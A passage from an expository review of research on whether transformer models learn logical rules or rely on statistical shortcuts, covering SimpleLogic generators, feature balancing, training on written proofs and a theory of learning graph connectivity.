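Two networks trained on MNLI quickly recovered on sentences with "and true is true" added. One needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the original training set, to close over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on these sentences and on the original test. Neither recovered much on misspelled sentences. On a test of numerical reasoning, one network closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other with 750, but accuracy on the original test fell substantially.

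A network is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the numerical test. For instance, 35% of the test's examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same answer.

Rozen and colleagues object that a model whose score recovers after fine-tuning on a new dataset may only have adapted to regularities in that dataset. They fine-tuned BERT on comparisons such as "more than 7 years" and "more than 2 years", and after 10,000 examples it seemed to have learned them. When they then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples.

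If a model trained on problems from generator A fails on problems from generator B, researchers can fine-tune it on a few problems from B, then test it on both B and a third generator, C, whose problems follow the same rules but differ from those of A and B. If the model's score recovers only on B, that suggests it has adapted to B. If the score also recovers on C, that is better evidence that the model needed only a few examples to apply something general, although it may still be relying on a cue that B and C share.

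The results with Lyapunov functions come close to such a test. The 300 barrier examples that Alfarano and colleagues added also raised accuracy by ten points on forward-generated systems with ordinary Lyapunov functions. The model must therefore have learned something from them beyond the barrier format.

Two controls make inoculation easier to interpret. The experimenter should compare the AUC on B before and after fine-tuning, because a few examples may be enough to correct a displaced cut-off without improving the ranking. Fine-tuning a model that never trained on A also helps. If that model does equally well with the same few examples, the experimenter can't infer anything from the recovery about what the training on A achieved. The added problems also need a balanced mix of answers, or the model may learn to give the more common one.

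A failure to recover can also have more than one cause. There may be too few examples, as 100 would have been for Rozen and colleagues' numerical task, or the network may have too few layers for the required steps. Full training on B can help distinguish these causes. RoBERTa did well on random syllogisms after training on them, so a lack of capacity cannot be the main reason it failed on them after training on constructed ones.

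### Whether the training data determine the answer

A test may also require something that the training data don't determine. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) proposes a criterion for tasks that combine parts step by step along a tree. A training set is *fair* if a simple learner can solve the whole task after memorising the inputs and outputs it sees at each step. This learner knows the shape of the tree in advance, but not what happens at each step. A training set that shows every step with every possible input is always fair.

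Their smallest example uses the truth values T and F, the operators "implies" and "not", and an operator that changes nothing, here called "same". The training set has four sentences:

> T implies same F. T implies not F. F implies not T. F implies same T.

These sentences show "same" and "not" with both truth values, and "implies" with all four pairs of truth values. The learner can therefore evaluate the four remaining sentences, such as "T implies same T".

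However, it needs labels for the intermediate steps. If the labels give only the truth value of each whole sentence, a learner could get all four training sentences right while treating "same" as always producing F. It would then wrongly classify "T implies same T" as false.

Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair task from sentences containing words like "every" and "no". The task had three equally common answers, and they trained six networks on it with intermediate labels. Over five runs, the four standard networks averaged between 47% and 54%, while the two that combined the sentences along the correct tree averaged 80% and 90%. Because the training data were sufficient, Geiger and colleagues could attribute the failure to the design of the standard networks. None of the six was a transformer, so the result does not show what RoBERTa could learn.

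The syllogism datasets have no intermediate labels, so they do not meet this criterion. A weaker but still useful check is whether a wrong procedure can fit every training problem and fail on the test. One such procedure classifies a set of syllogisms as unsatisfiable only if it contains a contradictory path of two or more arrows. This fits all the constructed training problems but fails on random problems that contain only a one-arrow contradiction. So although both generators follow the same rules, the constructed data do not determine the answers to those random problems. Adding one-arrow contradictions to the training data would rule this procedure out.

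A test can be unfair even when the generator covers the problem space. With unlimited data, such a generator would eventually produce a counterexample to every wrong procedure, but 60,000 problems may leave many of them without a counterexample.

Schlegel and colleagues anticipate the complaint that it is unfair to expect a statistical model to learn patterns that are not obvious in its data. They reply that other researchers have claimed that models do this. Consistent errors on valid problems are enough to show that a model has not learned the rule, however little its training data revealed about it. The complaint matters if we blame the network for this failure, because that requires a fair test.

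## Finding the statistical features a model relies on

When a model fails on another generator's problems and no simpler cause explains the failure, the model has probably learned a procedure that works only on problems like those in its training data. Such a procedure may depend on *statistical features*, measurable properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. For example, a given statement is more likely to follow from a longer list of rules, but the list's length doesn't determine whether it does. Zhang and colleagues used their SimpleLogic puzzles to test whether a model relies on one of these features.

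### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

Each rule in a SimpleLogic puzzle has one to three conditions, and the predicates come from a list of 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings play no part. In this small puzzle, the query is the statement that the model has to judge true or false:

> If calm and kind, then brave. If brave, then honest. If proud, then honest. If honest and rich, then happy. Alice is calm. Alice is kind. Query: Alice is honest.

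*Forward chaining* solves every such puzzle. It starts with the facts, applies each rule whose conditions it has already proved, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new follows. Here the first round proves that Alice is brave and the second proves that she is honest, so the answer is true. If the query were "Alice is happy", the answer would be false, because nothing proves that Alice is rich and unproved statements count as false.

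The *depth* of a provable query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, which is two in this example. For an unprovable query, depth is how far back from the query a search must go to find a dead end in every possible proof. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6.

### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues chose parameters by hand that make the standard 12-layer version of BERT solve every puzzle of up to ten steps. This shows that BERT's network can represent forward chaining, so if BERT fails on these puzzles, the cause is something else.

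The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for a predicate and a truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the layer fills the empty slots with dummy conditions that are always true. It stores a fact as a rule with nothing but dummy conditions. Each later layer then carries out one round of forward chaining in two stages:

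1. It compares each condition's code with the codes of all the conclusions and copies the truth value of the match. The copied value is between 0.8 and 1 if the predicate has a proof so far, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.
2. It combines a rule's three copied values, a, b and c, into a new truth value for the rule's conclusion:

$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.4)]$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, which makes the result 1. If any condition is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

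The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training can find them.

### Rule-Priority and Label-Priority

Since nearly all uniformly sampled puzzles have the maximum size, Zhang and colleagues wrote two other generators. Both start by drawing the number of predicates and the number of rules, so that puzzles of every size are reasonably common. *Rule-Priority* computes the answer last:

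1. Write each rule by picking one to three conditions and a different predicate as the conclusion, all at random.
2. Pick the facts and the query at random.
3. Run forward chaining to find the answer.

*Label-Priority* chooses the answers first:

1. Divide the predicates into layers and label each one true or false by a coin flip.
2. For every predicate above the first layer, write a rule whose conditions come from the layer directly below and have the same label as the predicate.
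3. Add random rules until the puzzle has enough, rejecting any that would derive a false predicate from true ones.
4. Use the true predicates in the first layer as the facts.
5. Pick a query at random and use its label as the answer.

The labels are always correct because each true predicate above the first layer has a rule that derives it from true predicates below, and no rule derives a false predicate from true ones.

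Rule-Priority can generate every puzzle in the problem space, but Label-Priority, as Zhang and colleagues describe it in their appendix, cannot, although they state that both do. For example, it cannot generate a puzzle in which A is the only fact, "if A, then B" is the only rule for B, and "if A and B, then C" is the only rule for C. Because C is true but not a fact, it must be above the first layer and have a rule whose conditions are all in the layer below. A and B must therefore be in the same layer. That layer must be the first, because A is a fact, but every true statement in the first layer is a fact, and B is true without being one. These missing puzzles may partly explain the poor transfer from Label-Priority to Rule-Priority, but they cannot explain poor transfer in the other direction, because Rule-Priority covers every puzzle.

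### Accuracy at each depth

The published version of the study describes datasets of 280,000 puzzles from each generator, 40,000 at each depth, while the preprint gives twice these numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of BERT on each dataset. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and also reported how common each answer is at each depth of the Rule-Priority test. The last row of the table uses their figures to show the score for always giving the more common answer. The other rows are Zhang and colleagues' results, in per cent:

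| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
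| More common answer | Rule-Priority | 80 | 75 | 65 | 54 | 60 | 70 | 76 |

The model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles transferred well to Label-Priority puzzles up to depth 3. Transfer then declined steeply, and the transfer gap was about 42 points at depth 6. The model trained on Label-Priority puzzles failed much sooner, with a gap of about 47 points at depth 2.

Its accuracy then rose from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. The share of Rule-Priority test puzzles whose correct answer is "false" also rises with depth, from 35% to 76%, so a model that mostly answered "false" would show a similar rise without being better at harder puzzles. From depth 1 onwards, the model did little or no better than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

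Enström and colleagues used the same training settings and random seeds and found the same overall pattern. Their model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored 50.0% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6. But their model trained on Label-Priority puzzles scored 92.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 1, compared with 66.9% for Zhang and colleagues' model. Enström and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to factors like different hardware. Because results can differ this much between runs, a single cell of the table is weak evidence, but both experiments show large losses at greater depths.

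Training on both generators did not solve the problem. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6% on new depth-6 puzzles from that mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered Label-Priority slightly so that queries tend to have more alternative proofs. On the altered generator's puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 98.1% at depth 0 to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, explain that the alteration adds rules that derive true predicates from predicates in the same layer or later ones, which creates more circular chains of rules.

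Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the altered puzzles, so some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because those puzzles are harder. But a model that had learned forward chaining would be just as accurate on puzzles with circular chains or extra proofs. High accuracy on puzzles from two generators therefore did not show that the model had learned the rule.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

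Zhang and colleagues looked for a simple property that a model could use to reach high in-distribution accuracy without forward chaining, and began with the number of rules. Adding a rule can create a proof but never removes one, so puzzles with more rules should have "true" as their answer more often. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

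The number of facts works in the same way. Rules with many conditions have the opposite effect, because every condition needs a proof before the rule applies. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues defined the *branching factor*, the average number of predicates per statement:

$$\text{branching factor}=\frac{\text{number of facts}+\text{total length of the rules}}{\text{number of facts}+\text{number of rules}}$$

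A rule's length here counts both its conditions and its conclusion. The puzzle about Alice has two facts and four rules whose lengths add up to ten, so its branching factor is (2 + 10)/(2 + 4) = 2. In Rule-Priority data, the share of true answers falls as the branching factor rises.

Zhang and colleagues found that all three properties also predict the answer in Label-Priority and uniformly sampled data, but that the relationship between the number of rules and the answer differs slightly between generators. A model that relies on the number of rules would therefore make mistakes when the generator changes.

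Zhang and colleagues argue that such correlations should exist in any dataset not deliberately built to prevent them, because adding rules never removes a proof. But this argument assumes that the rest of the puzzle stays the same when rules are added, and a generator can choose the rest to suit the number of rules. Label-Priority, as described, does this, because it draws the number of rules before it flips a coin for each label. The number of rules should therefore not predict the answer before any puzzles are discarded. The correlation they found in Label-Priority data may come from selecting puzzles by depth, which can remove more true puzzles than false ones at some sizes and more false ones at others.

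### Balancing one feature

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether models relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the Rule-Priority data in which that number no longer predicted the answer, then compared models trained on the original and modified data.

Discarding surplus true or false puzzles at each number of rules would balance the labels, but it would also leave very few large puzzles. The number of puzzles with 38 rules would fall only from 6,860 to 6,822, while the number with 80 rules would fall from 2,322 to 339. Any change in the model's behaviour could then come from the shortage of large puzzles. Zhang and colleagues therefore balanced the labels while keeping the size of the dataset and the distribution of rule counts the same.

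These requirements make balancing expensive. Suppose that a share p of the puzzles with a given number of rules have the more common answer. Discarding the surplus leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of these puzzles. To preserve the distribution, the builder can keep no larger a fraction at any other number of rules, so the original pool must be larger than the final dataset by a factor of

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

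The most lopsided rule count determines k. For 80 rules, where p is 92.7%, k is about 7. Balancing puzzles with up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times the data and about 200 hours on a 40-core computer. Zhang and colleagues instead spent 20 hours drawing ten times the data and balanced only puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the dataset.

The table shows accuracy at depth 6:

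| Training data | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first row shows that the original model lost 7.2 points when the number of rules stopped predicting the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had been using this feature. But balancing also greatly increases the share of large puzzles whose answer is "false", and the model may have been trained on too few of these. In the original data, the answer was "false" for only about 170 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules. The direction of the errors would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that relies on the number of rules should wrongly answer "true" on large puzzles and "false" on small ones.

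Retraining on balanced data gives stronger evidence. The balanced training set had the same size and distribution of rule counts as the original, but the model trained on it scored 10.8 points higher on Label-Priority puzzles, which neither model was trained on. Enström and colleagues found a gain of 7.2 points in the same comparison, from 50.0% to 57.2%. Zhang and colleagues also report that T5 failed to transfer between generators and improved after balancing, so the effect is not limited to BERT.

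However, the number of rules explains only part of the failure. A model trained on Label-Priority puzzles scored 99.0% at depth 6, so balancing closed about a quarter of the 42-point gap there, and about a quarter of the gap at depth 5. Puzzles with more than 80 rules stayed unbalanced and may account for some of the remaining gap, but other features probably contribute too.

The same test works for any feature a program can compute, but the builder first needs some idea of which features to try and whether the data contain useful ones at all. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) ran a quick check in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*. They took a version of RoBERTa trained only on ordinary text, froze its parameters, and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier scored 61.2% on SimpleLogic and 50.0% on RuleTaker, where always giving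 the same answer would also have scored 50%. The frozen network had not been trained to solve these puzzles, so its success on SimpleLogic probably came from surface features such as length.

Pirozelli and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on SimpleLogic, froze it again and trained a new classifier for RuleTaker. The classifier scored only 51.0%, so the network had learned almost nothing from SimpleLogic that helped with RuleTaker. The two datasets differ in their wording and kinds of rules as well as their generators, so this result is weaker evidence about statistical features than the balancing experiment.

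### The cost of balancing several features

Several features together can predict the answer better than any one of them, which makes them harder to balance. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost for one combination in the Rule-Priority data:

| Puzzles with | True answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
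| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible. They add that some features may be too complex for anyone to identify.

Vompa and Tammet give an example of a feature that is easy to miss. Earlier datasets balanced unprovable puzzles by how far a search must go back from the query, which was meant to equalise difficulty. In Rule-Priority data, this does not balance the number of rounds that forward chaining can run before nothing new follows. Forward chaining stops after a few rounds on most unprovable puzzles, so a puzzle's overall complexity helps predict its answer.

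The figures for how many puzzles must be generated apply only to down-sampling, which relies on the generator producing the rarer answer by chance. If only 0.9% of the puzzles with some combination of features are false, the generator must draw about 111 puzzles with that combination to get one false one. Editing a true puzzle can produce a false one almost immediately. Reversing a rule, as Schlegel and colleagues did to make their satisfiable twins, leaves every word count unchanged. In the puzzle about Alice, changing "If brave, then honest" to "If honest, then brave" makes the query unprovable but preserves the number of facts, the number of rules and the branching factor.

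This edit also reduces the number of rules that conclude "honest" from two to one, and a model could learn to count them. Replacing "If brave, then honest" with "If rich, then honest" would avoid this but change how often "brave" and "rich" appear. Editing takes much less work than discarding, but it may introduce new features.

Vompa and Tammet automated such edits with a program that turns provable puzzles into unprovable ones and vice versa, usually by removing a rule or fact and adding another that keeps the puzzle's statistics similar. The table shows the correlation between each of three features and the answer, before and after they added the edited puzzles. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

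| Feature | Rule-Priority, before | Rule-Priority, after | Label-Priority, before | Label-Priority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |

The edits nearly eliminated the correlation between the number of rules and the answer without mass down-sampling, and reduced several other correlations at the same time. But the number of rules that conclude the query still predicted the answer to some extent in Rule-Priority data.

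Features with low correlations may still be useful to a model. Among the edited Rule-Priority puzzles, the correlation with the number of rules was −0.247, which offset the positive correlation in the originals. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model that can tell edited puzzles from originals could still use the number of rules by interpreting it in opposite ways for the two groups.

To measure the effect on transfer, Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles and tested them on Label-Priority puzzles up to depth 6. When the training also included written proofs, adding the edited puzzles raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 points on average. Without written proofs, the average change was −0.6 points, with a wide margin of error. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing left to learn from once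 the shortcuts are gone.

Zhang and colleagues are right that nobody can check every possible feature. Nor can a dataset be free of features that predict the answer, since whether forward chaining reaches the query is itself a feature of the puzzle and predicts the answer perfectly. Balancing only needs to weaken the features that a network would learn instead of forward chaining. The inefficiency of down-sampling doesn't show that this is impossible, and a generator designed to avoid shortcuts may be far more efficient.

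### Training on written proofs

In all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only puzzles and answers. Enström and colleagues added proofs to the same puzzles and fine-tuned BART, a transformer that can write text, in two ways. One model wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. The other chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applied the rule, added the conclusion to the facts and gave the updated puzzle back to the model. The table gives accuracy over all depths, with their BERT results for comparison:

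| Training data | Test data | Answer only (BERT) | Whole proof | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.98% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

Models trained to write whole proofs still relied on shortcuts. Balancing the number of rules in the Rule-Priority data raised the whole-proof model's accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles from 75.2% to 83.2%, which suggests that it had been relying on the number of rules. On Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6, the model trained on whole Label-Priority proofs correctly answered only 3% of the provable queries, but still scored 76.5% because the correct answer to most queries was "false".

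Working one step at a time nearly eliminated the transfer gap. At each step, the model only has to find a rule whose conditions are all among the facts, or recognise that it should stop. The total number of rules is of little use in making that choice. The program also keeps track of what the model has proved, so the result shows that the combined system transfers, not that BART alone learned forward chaining.

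Other differences complicate the comparison between whole proofs and single steps. Splitting the proofs into steps produced nearly four million training examples, far more than the whole-proof model had. The whole proofs came from a method that works backwards from the query, while the single steps came from forward chaining. Enström and colleagues suggest that the whole-proof model may have struggled with the way these proofs represent failed attempts.

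Writing out steps can also introduce a new shortcut. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes a model that wrote out its search to decide whether two points in a graph were connected. All the graphs had 24 points, but the search took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model was perfect on new graphs like those in training but failed on the longer searches, because it had adapted to the number of steps.

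Vompa and Tammet found that training a model on both written reasoning and direct answers raised the accuracy of its direct answers on Label-Priority puzzles by an average of 18.9 points. To answer directly, a model must do all its reasoning in one pass through the network. An 8-layer model trained with all their improvements scored 95% on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6 but only 62% on Label-Priority puzzles of the same depth. As they increased the number of layers to 128, direct answers became as accurate as written reasoning on Label-Priority puzzles up to depth 6. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network needs only 12 layers for ten steps, so training evidently found a solution that uses far more layers.

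Larger models that write out their reasoning can do well on puzzles from both generators without being trained on either dataset for the experiment. Vompa and Tammet gave Qwen 3, a model with about 30 billion parameters, one worked example and asked it to reason step by step. It scored above 90% on both Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles. When they asked for only the answer, the models they tested at this size fell to about 50% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 2 or more.

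Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested larger commercial models on SimpleLogic-style puzzles with depths of up to 11. They used one version with ordinary adjectives and another that replaced the adjectives with random strings of characters, which doesn't affect the logic. GPT-5 solved every puzzle in both versions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives but 65% with random strings. Small models they fine-tuned on puzzles with adjectives scored between 71% and 76% with adjectives and between 53% and 61% with random strings.

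## Why training can favour a shortcut over the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues constructed parameters by hand to show that BERT can represent forward chaining, but training produced a model that relied partly on the number of rules. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simpler task where they could work out how each kind of training problem changes the network's parameters. They conclude that training favours a shortcut when too many of the problems need more steps than the network's layers can carry out.

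### Connectivity and matrix powers

A graph consists of points, called *nodes*, and *edges* that join pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges in the shortest such path. A *component* is a group of nodes that are connected to each other but to nothing else. The model receives a graph and must decide whether each pair of nodes is connected.

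The graph takes the form of an *adjacency matrix*, A, with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if each node had an edge to itself. For a chain of three nodes, the matrix and its square are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\2&3&2\\1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

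Each entry of A² counts the two-step walks between two nodes, where each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node. No edge joins nodes 1 and 3, so their entry in A is 0, but their entry in A² is 1 because of the walk through node 2. The entry in A² for nodes 1 and 2 is 2, because a walk can follow the edge on either the first or the second step.

Each entry of Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks between two nodes. The entry is always zero for unconnected nodes, but for connected nodes it becomes positive once k reaches the distance between them, and it stays positive because a walk can remain at a node for a step. A high enough power of A therefore shows which nodes are connected in any graph. The power needed is the graph's *diameter*, which Ye and colleagues define as the greatest distance between any two connected nodes.

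### Random graphs, chains and cliques

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, showing each one once. Each graph had 20 nodes and included each of the 190 possible edges with probability 0.08. On new random graphs, the models got nearly every graph completely right. But they scored near zero on graphs from two other generators, one that made two separate ten-node chains and one that made two separate ten-node *cliques*, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Neither a search over training settings nor extra layers solved the problem. One wrong pair makes a whole graph count as wrong, so the models may still have judged most pairs correctly.

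This generator gives every 20-node graph a nonzero probability, so it has coverage. A billion draws should include about three graphs made of two ten-node chains. The probability of drawing a graph made of two ten-node cliques is below one in 10⁹⁷.

### How far a given number of layers can reach

For the theory, Ye and colleagues used a simplified network called a *disentangled transformer*. A standard layer adds its output to the numbers it received, but a layer in this network places its output beside them, which makes the calculation easier to follow. The network starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

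$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(hWh^{\top}\right)h$$

Here n is the number of nodes and W holds the layer's adjustable weights. The part in brackets gives every pair of nodes a score, which determines how much information one copies from the other. At the end, the network adds up its n-by-n blocks and classifies two nodes as connected if their entry in the sum is positive.

If W is the identity matrix, a layer that receives Aᵐ can multiply three copies of it, which gives A³ᵐ. One layer therefore reaches distance 3, two layers reach 9, and L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ.

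Ye and colleagues prove that no other choice of non-negative weights does better. If each node already holds information about nodes up to distance r, and the network never links separate components, then a node i can copy from a node k only if both hold information about some common node. That puts k within 2r of i, and k's information comes from at most r further away, so each layer can at most triple the reach.

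A network that does link separate components makes a mistake on some graph, and later layers cannot cancel it because no weight is negative. Ye and colleagues show how to add a path of length 3ᴸ + 1 elsewhere in the graph without removing this mistake. Either way, the network fails on some graph with that diameter.

Trained networks reached the same limit of 3ᴸ edges for L layers, which Ye and colleagues call the model's *capacity*. A two-layer disentangled transformer was over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart but unreliable beyond that. The limit was 27 edges for a three-layer disentangled transformer and 9 for a standard two-layer transformer.

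The greatest distance is 9 in the two-chain graphs and 1 in the two-clique graphs. Both are within the capacity of two layers, so a lack of layers did not cause the models to fail on these graphs.

### Composing steps and counting degrees

Renumbering the nodes doesn't change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer treats all numberings alike and has no negative weights, its weights split into two parts. One is built from the identity matrix and the other from J, a matrix filled with ones. In the simplest case, with a single block A and two coefficients a and b, the scores are

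$$A(aI+bJ)A=aA^2+b\,dd^{\top}$$

where d lists the nodes' *degrees*, the number of edges at each node, including its edge to itself. The first term counts two-step walks, so it composes steps along the graph. The second multiplies the degrees of the two nodes. It is positive for every pair, whether or not they are connected.

A node's degree helps predict connectivity in random graphs. With the settings above, about one node in five has degree zero, which is enough to show that it is connected to no other node. Nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component.

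They are much less useful for a graph made of two chains, 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8:

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Three-step walks | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 2 and 6 | No | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Nodes 3 and 6 have the same degree, but node 2 is connected to node 3 and not to node 6, so no rule that uses only the two nodes' degrees can get both pairs right. A rule that predicts a connection whenever the product of the degrees is at least 4 is right about nodes 1 and 4 but wrong about nodes 2 and 6. Counting three-step walks gives the right answer for all three pairs, and one layer can do this.

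### How the training graphs decide which part grows

During training, each pair of nodes pushes the degree-counting part up or down. Let p be the model's probability that the pair is connected, and let g be the amount by which a slightly larger degree-counting part would raise the pair's score. Apart from a constant factor, the average loss then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{not connected}}g_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,g_{ij}\right]$$

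Training shrinks the degree-counting part if this quantity is positive and enlarges it if the quantity is negative. Unconnected pairs push the degree-counting part down because it raises their scores too. Connected pairs push it up, but only while the model's confidence in them is low, because the factor (1 − p)/p falls from 99 when p is 0.01 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Early in training, the model's predictions for most connected pairs are uncertain, so both parts grow. In an experiment with one layer, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The step-composing part then learns to recognise the connected pairs within its reach, and those pairs stop pushing the degree-counting part up. It cannot recognise connected pairs further apart than the model's capacity, so those pairs keep pushing the degree-counting part up. A single connected pair with p at 0.01 offsets the push from 99 unconnected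 pairs with the same g.

Connected graphs beyond capacity therefore strengthen the degree-counting part, while graphs with several components tend to weaken it. Ye and colleagues prove that if the push from unconnected pairs is stronger, training can settle only where the degree-counting part is zero. The theorem assumes this condition and doesn't establish how many graphs beyond capacity a training set can contain before the condition fails.

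Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, found a similar balance in a network that applies the same layer K times. After training, the part of its output that depends on the graph has the weight

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta}$$

where κ is the average number of components beyond the first and δ measures the error that remains after 3ᴷ steps along the graph. If κ is 3 and δ is 1, the weight is 0.75, and the rest of the output treats all pairs alike. More separate components raise the weight, and more unfinished work lowers it.

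The remaining bias grows when the layer runs more times than it did in training. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three repetitions on four-node chains and tested it on 16-node chains. It was fully accurate with six repetitions but made mistakes with fewer or more. Too many repetitions created false connections.

### Changing the training graphs

If graphs beyond the model's capacity cause the shortcut, removing them from the training data should weaken it. Ye and colleagues first tested this with random eight-node graphs on a one-layer disentangled transformer, which has a capacity of 3. When they kept only graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the step-composing part grew to nearly 100% of the sum of squared weights.

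They then varied the limit and tested the models on graphs made of two separate chains:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, below capacity | Learned | Not learned |
| 3, at capacity | Learned | Learned |
| 4, above capacity | Poor | Poor |

These results also depended on how many edges the training graphs had. With the limit at 3, the model learned the algorithm when the edge probability was between about 0.1 and 0.32.

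Limiting the training graphs to a diameter below the model's capacity failed for a different reason than setting the limit above it. Without graphs of diameter 3, the model had no examples that required its full capacity, and it didn't extend what it had learned to longer chains. Training problems should therefore go up to the model's capacity but not beyond it.

Even with a small share of graphs beyond capacity, the model solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the step-composing part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. Ye and colleagues infer a threshold for the share of node pairs beyond capacity but don't calculate it.

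The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer that had failed at first. When it was trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it learned to solve the two-chain graphs and did better on two cliques.

The failure of the deeper models is harder to explain. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, and nodes in a 20-node graph can be at most 19 edges apart, so none of its training graphs exceed its capacity. Yet Ye and colleagues report that adding layers didn't help. The lack of graphs at capacity may be part of the reason, but the one-layer model trained with a limit of 2 still learned chains of length 2. A deeper model trained on graphs with diameters of 9 or more should therefore have learned chains of length 9.

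### Does this explain the failures in logic?

The theory covers a simplified network with non-negative weights that treats all numberings of the nodes alike, trained on random graphs, some of them disconnected. Ye and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in their experiments. They did not force the weights to be non-negative, for example, and the trained networks still came close to the predicted two-part form. However, even their standard transformer received each graph as a matrix, whereas BERT and RoBERTa received their problems as sentences.

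Connectivity is close to the simplest kind of logic problem. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, point out that finding a path in a directed graph is equivalent to reasoning with rules of the form "if A, then B". The syllogism problems also reduce to following arrows from one noun to another. Most SimpleLogic rules, by contrast, have two or three conditions that must all hold, and powers of an adjacency matrix cannot express that requirement.

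The shortcuts are also similar. Adding an edge never disconnects two nodes, so the number of edges helps predict connectivity, much as the number of rules helps predict the answer in SimpleLogic.

But a lack of capacity, in Ye and colleagues' sense, cannot explain BERT's failure on SimpleLogic, because the training puzzles needed at most six steps and the hand-built network can carry out ten.

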